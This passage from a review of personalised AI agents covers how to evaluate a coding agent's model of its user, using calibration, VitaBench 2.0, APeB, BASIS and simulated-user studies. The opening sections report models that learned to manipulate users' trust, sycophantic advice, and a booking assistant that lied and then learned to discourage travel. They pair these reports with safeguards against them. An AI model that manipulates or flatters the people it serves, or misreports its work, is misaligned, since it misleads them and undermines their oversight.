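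They reply that every agent influences people, even by waiting, and that designers can restrain an agent's influence only if they model it. They suggest limiting how fast an agent may change someone's trust, but have not built such a limit. Carroll and colleagues agree that ignoring influence doesn't solve the problem, and compare it to trying to make a system fair by hiding people's sensitive traits from it. The experiments by Williams and colleagues support the reply, because those models learned to influence people though nobody designed them to.

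The argument justifies modelling influence but not rewarding it. An agent can predict that an explanation will restore the developer's trust without being rewarded for the increase. If a satisfaction reward is necessary, its effect depends on which feeling it rewards. Suppose the agent deletes a useful test in one clean-up out of ten. A reward for high trust encourages it to make the developer expect no mistakes, while a reward for accurate expectations encourages it to make them expect one in ten. A reward for accurate expectations still needs a separate measure of good work, because an agent that always fails is also easy to predict.

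### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The most direct safeguard is to score correctness separately from approval. For the date fault, one score would record whether the plan removes the cause and another whether the developer is likely to accept it. The agent could then look for a clearer way to present X instead of switching to Y. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that such scoring is feasible. Their automated grader first assesses whether a claim deserves agreement, then how far the reply agrees. It matched the majority of human judges on 92 per cent of 299 examples. The grader also counts a strong challenge to a valid claim as a mistake, so a model can't score well merely by disagreeing.

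Separate scores do not remove the pressure to win approval, as the falling helpfulness of Meta's chatbot shows. A judge can also miss subtler behaviour. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but learned to discourage people from travelling. Adding ordinary safety data, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, though it improved the models' scores on standard safety tests.

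Comparing the outcome with what the person would have chosen unaided can reveal influence that a correctness score would not. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how the person's preferences would have developed if the agent had done nothing. The support for this approach is theoretical, and inaction is hard to define for an agent that someone uses every day. In a modest version, the agent asks the developer, before showing any plan, whether they want the cause fixed or only need the tests to pass by Friday. The agent could also withhold its recommendation on a random share of tasks and compare the developer's choices with and without it. A difference would show that the agent had influenced the developer, but not whether it had informed them or worn them down.

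Testing with the profile removed is better supported by evidence. Jain and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues both detected sycophancy this way, and the comparison with another user's profile helped separate the effect of a matching profile from that of extra text. For the coding agent, an evaluator could submit the same failing tests with the developer's notes, without them, and with someone else's. The length of the agent's report may reasonably change, but its explanation of why the tests fail should not.

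The models Jain and colleagues tested gave sycophantic advice in 30 to 73 per cent of cases even without any context, so a reply generated without a profile can't be treated as a standard of correctness. Training can also produce behaviour that targets particular users, so evaluators need to include people who seem unusually trusting or dependent rather than rely on an average over typical users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether those tactics change what people believe or do. This distinction is useful because an attempt that fails with one developer may succeed with another.

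Showing people what the agent has inferred about them has the least direct support. Jain and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could display its profile of the user and show which details affected each reply, but did not test this. The large improvement when simulated users retracted a mistaken claim suggests that corrections work once someone makes them. But people are less likely to correct an inference that is flattering or convenient, and a list of stored memories doesn't show which options the agent left out because of them. The coding agent could write, "You usually approve local workarounds, so I was going to suggest one. It would leave a fault in the date storage, which I can also fix." The developer can then reject the inference and choose the fix, which they could not do if the agent had offered only the workaround.

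## Testing whether a model of the person improves the work

A coding agent might keep notes on a developer, ask sensible questions and predict the developer's replies, yet do no better work than it would for a stranger. An evaluator can test whether knowing the person helps by varying what the agent knows about them while keeping the language model, the tools and the failing tests the same.

1. Run the agent without a user model. It sees the request and the project but no notes or past conversations.
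2. Run it with the developer's own profile. If the profile is useful, the results should be better than in the first run.
3. Run it with another developer's profile of similar length. If this helps just as much, the improvement came from the extra text or from general hints about developers.
4. Change a preference midway. After ten tasks, for example, the developer starts wanting obsolete tests deleted. The evaluator counts the mistakes the agent makes before it adapts, and checks that it still respects the preferences that did not change.

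Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so each condition needs several runs. The evaluator should also measure task quality, the person's effort and calibration separately, because an agent that asks about every test could score perfectly on quality and still waste much of the developer's time. Quality means that the agent fixed the fault and kept the right tests, judged by what the developer says they wanted. Effort includes the messages the developer wrote, the minutes they spent reviewing and the edits they made afterwards.

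### A calibration check

An agent's predictions are calibrated if, for example, events to which it gives a probability of 0.8 happen about 80 per cent of the time. If the agent predicts acceptance at 0.8 in 100 cases and the developer accepts 62, its predictions were too high. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, so a lower score is better.

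Agent: 0.62 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.38 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.268

Always predicting 0.62: 0.62 × (1 − 0.62)² + 0.38 × (0 − 0.62)² = 0.236

The agent did worse than a rule that gives every case the same probability, so its model of the person adds nothing here. The difference of 0.032 is the square of the agent's overconfidence, 0.8 − 0.62. Since nobody knows the 62 per cent in advance, a fair comparison would set the rule's probability from earlier cases.

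Lowering every prediction to 0.62 would make the agent calibrated, but it still couldn't tell which plans the developer will reject. Suppose instead that it gives 50 plans a probability of 0.9, of which the developer accepts 45, and the other 50 a probability of 0.34, of which the developer accepts 17. The developer still accepts 62 plans in total, but the Brier score falls to 0.157 because the agent can now tell the two groups apart.

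The overconfidence also affects what the agent does. If a correction loses 4 points and a question loses 1, the agent should act without asking only if the probability of acceptance is above 0.75. An agent that estimates 0.8 will act, but the true rate is 0.62, so it should ask. Evaluators need many cases to detect this, because even if 0.8 were correct, the developer would accept six or fewer plans out of ten about 12 per cent of the time.

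### Questions about stories

The easiest tests of theory of mind to run give a language model a story and a multiple-choice question. In the classic version, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone else moves it, and the model must predict where the character will look for it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) gives two criteria for a valid test, taken from the psychologists Quesque and Rossetti. The test must require the model to distinguish what the other person believes from the information the model has, and it must rule out simpler explanations for a correct answer, such as matching keywords. The second criterion is hard to meet because language models have been trained on many such stories.

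These tests also cover little of what an agent needs. Yin and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which 75.5 per cent of theory-of-mind measures dealt only with beliefs, leaving out desires, intentions and emotions. According to *DialToM* (2026), leading models in several newer tests could track someone's mental state but failed to act on it.

In live work, the agent's own replies affect what the person says next, and there is rarely a single correct reply. Gong and colleagues found that better scores on story tests brought no significant gains in maths, coding or editing, and that the training sometimes made models worse in other areas. A version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on theory-of-mind stories lost 6.6 points in physics, and a version trained by reinforcement learning received lower ratings for ethics in counselling conversations.

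These experiments used two old models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, and the maths, coding and editing results came from simulated users. Still, anyone choosing a coding agent with a story test should first show that the test predicts results in coding. Without that evidence, the test is best used to reject agents that cannot answer simple questions about beliefs.

### VitaBench 2.0: orders and bookings over time

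More realistic benchmarks give the agent a long history with one person and a series of tasks. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) has 56 invented users who order deliveries, visit shops and restaurants, and book travel. The agent has 66 tools. Each user has at least ten tasks in chronological order, and between tasks the agent receives new conversations and records of searches, purchases and reviews. Many of these records are irrelevant. The paper gives the number of preferences as more than 2,000 in its main text but more than 1,000 in its appendix.

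Users' preferences appear, disappear and change over time. One user, a teacher, orders fruit tea and remarks that only watermelon flavour still tastes refreshing, so later orders should be for watermelon. The researchers' instructions for building ordering tasks call for at least 40 products. Only one product should fit both the request and the user's preferences, and the shop selling it must not have the highest rating, so an agent that picks the most popular option will usually fail.

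Some tasks require the agent to ask a question. In one, the user drinks strong coffee in the morning and weak coffee in the afternoon, and asks for a coffee before a meeting without giving the meeting time. The agent should remember the preference and ask when the meeting is.

The researchers ran each task four times under three conditions: the agent could read the full history, keep its own notes, or search stored records for entries similar to the request. The figures are percentages of tasks completed with the models' reasoning modes on.

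| Model | Full history | Own notes | Search | Right all four times, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3 | 45.4 | 43.0 | 33.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 47.4 | 42.8 | 33.9 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2 | 44.9 | 43.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5 | 44.1 | 42.1 | 41.0 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1 | 37.8 | 32.0 | 10.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, though newer models have since overtaken all of these. Chen and colleagues conclude that most models do worse when they rely on memory. Their results for notes are more mixed, with 14 of the 27 model configurations doing better with their own notes than with the full history. The six that scored highest with the full history all did worse with notes. Note-taking therefore seems to help models that struggle with long texts, but to lose information that stronger models could have used.

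Most errors involved preferences. In the failures analysed, two DeepSeek models often missed a preference in the history, or ignored it and chose something popular or highly rated. Even when given the true preferences, the DeepSeek models averaged only 52.7 per cent and the Claude models 51.2. Tasks that required the agent to find missing information were harder, with the Claude models averaging 27.4 per cent, compared with 46.0 on the ordinary personalised tasks.

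VitaBench 2.0 covers only part of the procedure above. Its main results include no agent without a history, so they don't show how much the history helped. Preferences change midway and scores fall as the tasks go on, but the histories also grow longer, which could also explain the decline. GPT-4.1 plays the simulated user and is instructed to answer questions about preferences with phrases such as "whatever" or "you decide", except where a task depends on a question. In other tasks, an agent therefore gains nothing from checking an uncertain preference, even when checking is sensible.

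### APeB: what real shoppers bought

*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) draws 5,648 cases from records of real behaviour on a platform where people watch videos and shop. In each case, someone searched at least twice, looked at ten or more products or videos, and bought something within 30 minutes. The model receives the shopper's search and up to 60 days of earlier activity, on average 187 interactions. It must pick out the purchase from about 14 products, all of which the shopper had viewed.

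The researchers compared an early, vague search, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), with the last specific one, such as "oversized long-sleeve". In the main comparison of eight models, GPT-5.2 had the best result for vague searches, ranking the purchased product first 26.9 per cent of the time. It did so with its reasoning mode on, after another model had used the history to rewrite the search. UniSAR, a conventional recommender trained on past purchases, reached 25.9 per cent. For specific searches, GPT-5.2 reached 43.3 per cent when it could look up details over several steps. When the alternatives were random products, it found the purchase 95.9 per cent of the time even after a vague search, so most of the difficulty lies in choosing between products that the shopper seriously considered.

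Models often misjudged from the search what kind of product the shopper wanted, so they looked for the wrong evidence in the shopper's history. Letting them retrieve more information helped little when the search was vague. Automated judges scored what the models retrieved from the history at 49 out of 100 for usefulness, compared with 68 for details of the products on offer. Rewriting the search beforehand raised the share of correct first choices by an average of 1.7 percentage points, a small but statistically reliable gain.

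Yang and colleagues also ran the test with another person's history. In 500 cases, models compared the purchased product with one alternative at a time. GPT-5.2 chose correctly 70.8 per cent of the time without a history, 68.1 per cent with someone else's and 83.1 per cent with the shopper's own. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the models used information about the particular person. When GPT-5.2 had to choose from the whole list after a vague search, however, the shopper's history raised its success rate only from 23.8 to 25.6 per cent.

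A score of 26.9 per cent looks less poor when compared with how people did. On 100 cases with vague searches, people ranked the purchased item first 34 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 25 per cent of the time. With specific searches, people scored 40 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 38 per cent. Much of what determines a purchase evidently isn't in the record, including what the platform displayed and had in stock. The model cannot ask the shopper anything, so APeB tests inference but not the effort of working together.

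### When the person is mistaken

In both benchmarks, the user's request is vague at worst, but users can also ask for the wrong thing, as a developer might after wrongly concluding that the team has dropped the export feature. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined real coding sessions and judged 47 per cent of the instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. Agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1 per cent of those cases.

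BASIS contains 390 written cases about software, education, culture and personal preferences, each built around a mistaken belief. In one example, a program gives a missing-module error and the user asks the agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling the package would follow the instruction without fixing the error.

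The researchers compared two ways of asking for a solution. In one, the model helped the user directly. In the other, it first had to state what the user believed and what sort of person they were, then use this in its answer. The table shows the solution scores, out of 100, averaged over the four subjects. The last column gives the scores with ten turns of earlier conversation added.

| Model | Solution only | Beliefs first | Beliefs first, with ten turns |
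|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

All six models improved when they considered the user's beliefs first. General step-by-step reasoning does not explain the gain, since it brought GPT-5.6 Sol only to 26.0. As with APeB, the information had to fit the person. When Ruan and colleagues gave models the beliefs and profile from a different case, the average score of every model they tested fell.

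However, every user in BASIS is mistaken, and an instruction to consider the user's beliefs may just make a model suspicious. An agent that doubted every request would score well here but annoy a developer who had checked that the feature was gone. A fair test would include cases where the user is right and count the false alarms. Another weakness is that the main automated judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the models under test, though its scores agreed closely with those of human experts on 300 samples, which limits the concern. For the coding agent, the result supports adding a quick step before it deletes the tests, in which it writes down what the developer seems to believe about the feature and checks that against the project.

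### How simulated users differ from people

Real users are slow and expensive, so many tests use a language model to play the person. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons of simulated and human users as scarce. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a large comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play customers of an airline or online shop in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators, with GPT-5.2 as the customer-service agent throughout.

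| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to supply all the details at once and complained less when something went wrong. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. It did better with most general-purpose simulators than with people. It did worse with four models specially trained to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

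More capable models were not reliably better simulators. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task results and ratings, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Prompting a simulator to behave more like the people in the study made some features more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated users are also poor judges of the experience. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more humanlike than people did and was more willing to use it again, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. People considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check marked as failures, which is a good reason to keep the person's judgement separate from the automatic score.

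An agent's success also depends on who is using it. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria work with a GPT-4o agent on 18 shopping tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent. Results with simulated users differed from those with the African American Vernacular English speakers by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the Standard American English speakers. A test that used only simulated users would have missed the difference between the two groups. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

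Simulation also appeared to underestimate the agent's performance on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. Chance may explain part of this, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by their results in five simulated runs. If the agent can complete a task one time in five, it has a 33 per cent chance of failing all five runs. The task would then count as impossible in simulation, and the agent would do better on it with people even if the simulator were perfect. This problem doesn't affect the dialect gap, because both groups worked from the same pool of tasks.

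### What results from simulation can support

An agent's score with one simulator is not an estimate of how it will do with people. Changing only the simulator raised the GPT-4o agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. Comparisons between two versions of an agent may be more reliable. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), adding a simulated human partner improved results with every simulator tested, although the size of the gain varied. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites one study that found similar effects in people and in simulated copies of them, and others that found simulators too cooperative or too well informed.

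Even comparing two agents on simulated users can mislead if one agent depends more on how the simulated users behave. An agent that never asks questions loses little when simulated users volunteer everything in their first message, but it could lose a lot with a developer who writes six words. The gains from Collaborative Theory of Mind, which trains an assistant to predict replies to its drafts, were measured only in simulation, so their size with real developers is unknown. A study with people supports CollabLLM, but *Ask Now, Use Later*, which found that agents rarely ask about lasting preferences, used only simulated users.

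Training and testing with the same simulator adds another risk, because an agent may do better with the simulator it was trained on than with others. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), two agents trained with different simulators each did better with their own after four rounds of training, but the pattern disappeared after eight. All the differences were within the noise, so the experiment is inconclusive. Testing with a simulator that wasn't used in training is an easy precaution.

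Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents holds. To judge the simulator itself, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares groups of real users with other real users and uses the lower end of their scores as the cutoff, which allows for differences between people. Neither method justifies applying findings from airline bookings to coding, which needs its own comparison.

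### What a convincing study with people would need

A study of the coding agent would have to follow developers on their own projects for months. In a single session, the agent has little to learn from and the developer's preferences have no time to change. Participants who act out a role also lose nothing if the agent deletes the wrong tests. On real projects, researchers could count the tests that developers later restore and the faults that appear after the work seemed finished.

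The researchers would randomly assign each developer to an agent with that developer's profile or to one with no profile. Having each developer switch between the two from task to task would require fewer people, but a developer who has just seen an agent delete the wrong thing will word the next request differently, whichever agent receives it. The condition with another person's profile could run on a separate copy of the project, so that mistakes don't damage the original.

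Such a study would have to be large. It would need about 550 independent tasks in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 62 to 70 per cent. But tasks from the same developer are not independent. If each developer contributes 20 tasks and the correlation between them is 0.1, the study needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many tasks, or about 1,600 tasks from 80 developers in each group.

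Measuring only the agent would leave much of the result unexplained. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* estimated that someone whose messages showed no sign of considering the AI's perspective would get no measurable benefit from its help, though the margin of error was wide. The same agent could therefore look useful with one group of developers and useless with another. Researchers would need to test each side's predictions of the other throughout the study. If acceptance rose only because developers had learned to write "fix the code and keep the tests", it would rise just as much for the agent without a profile.
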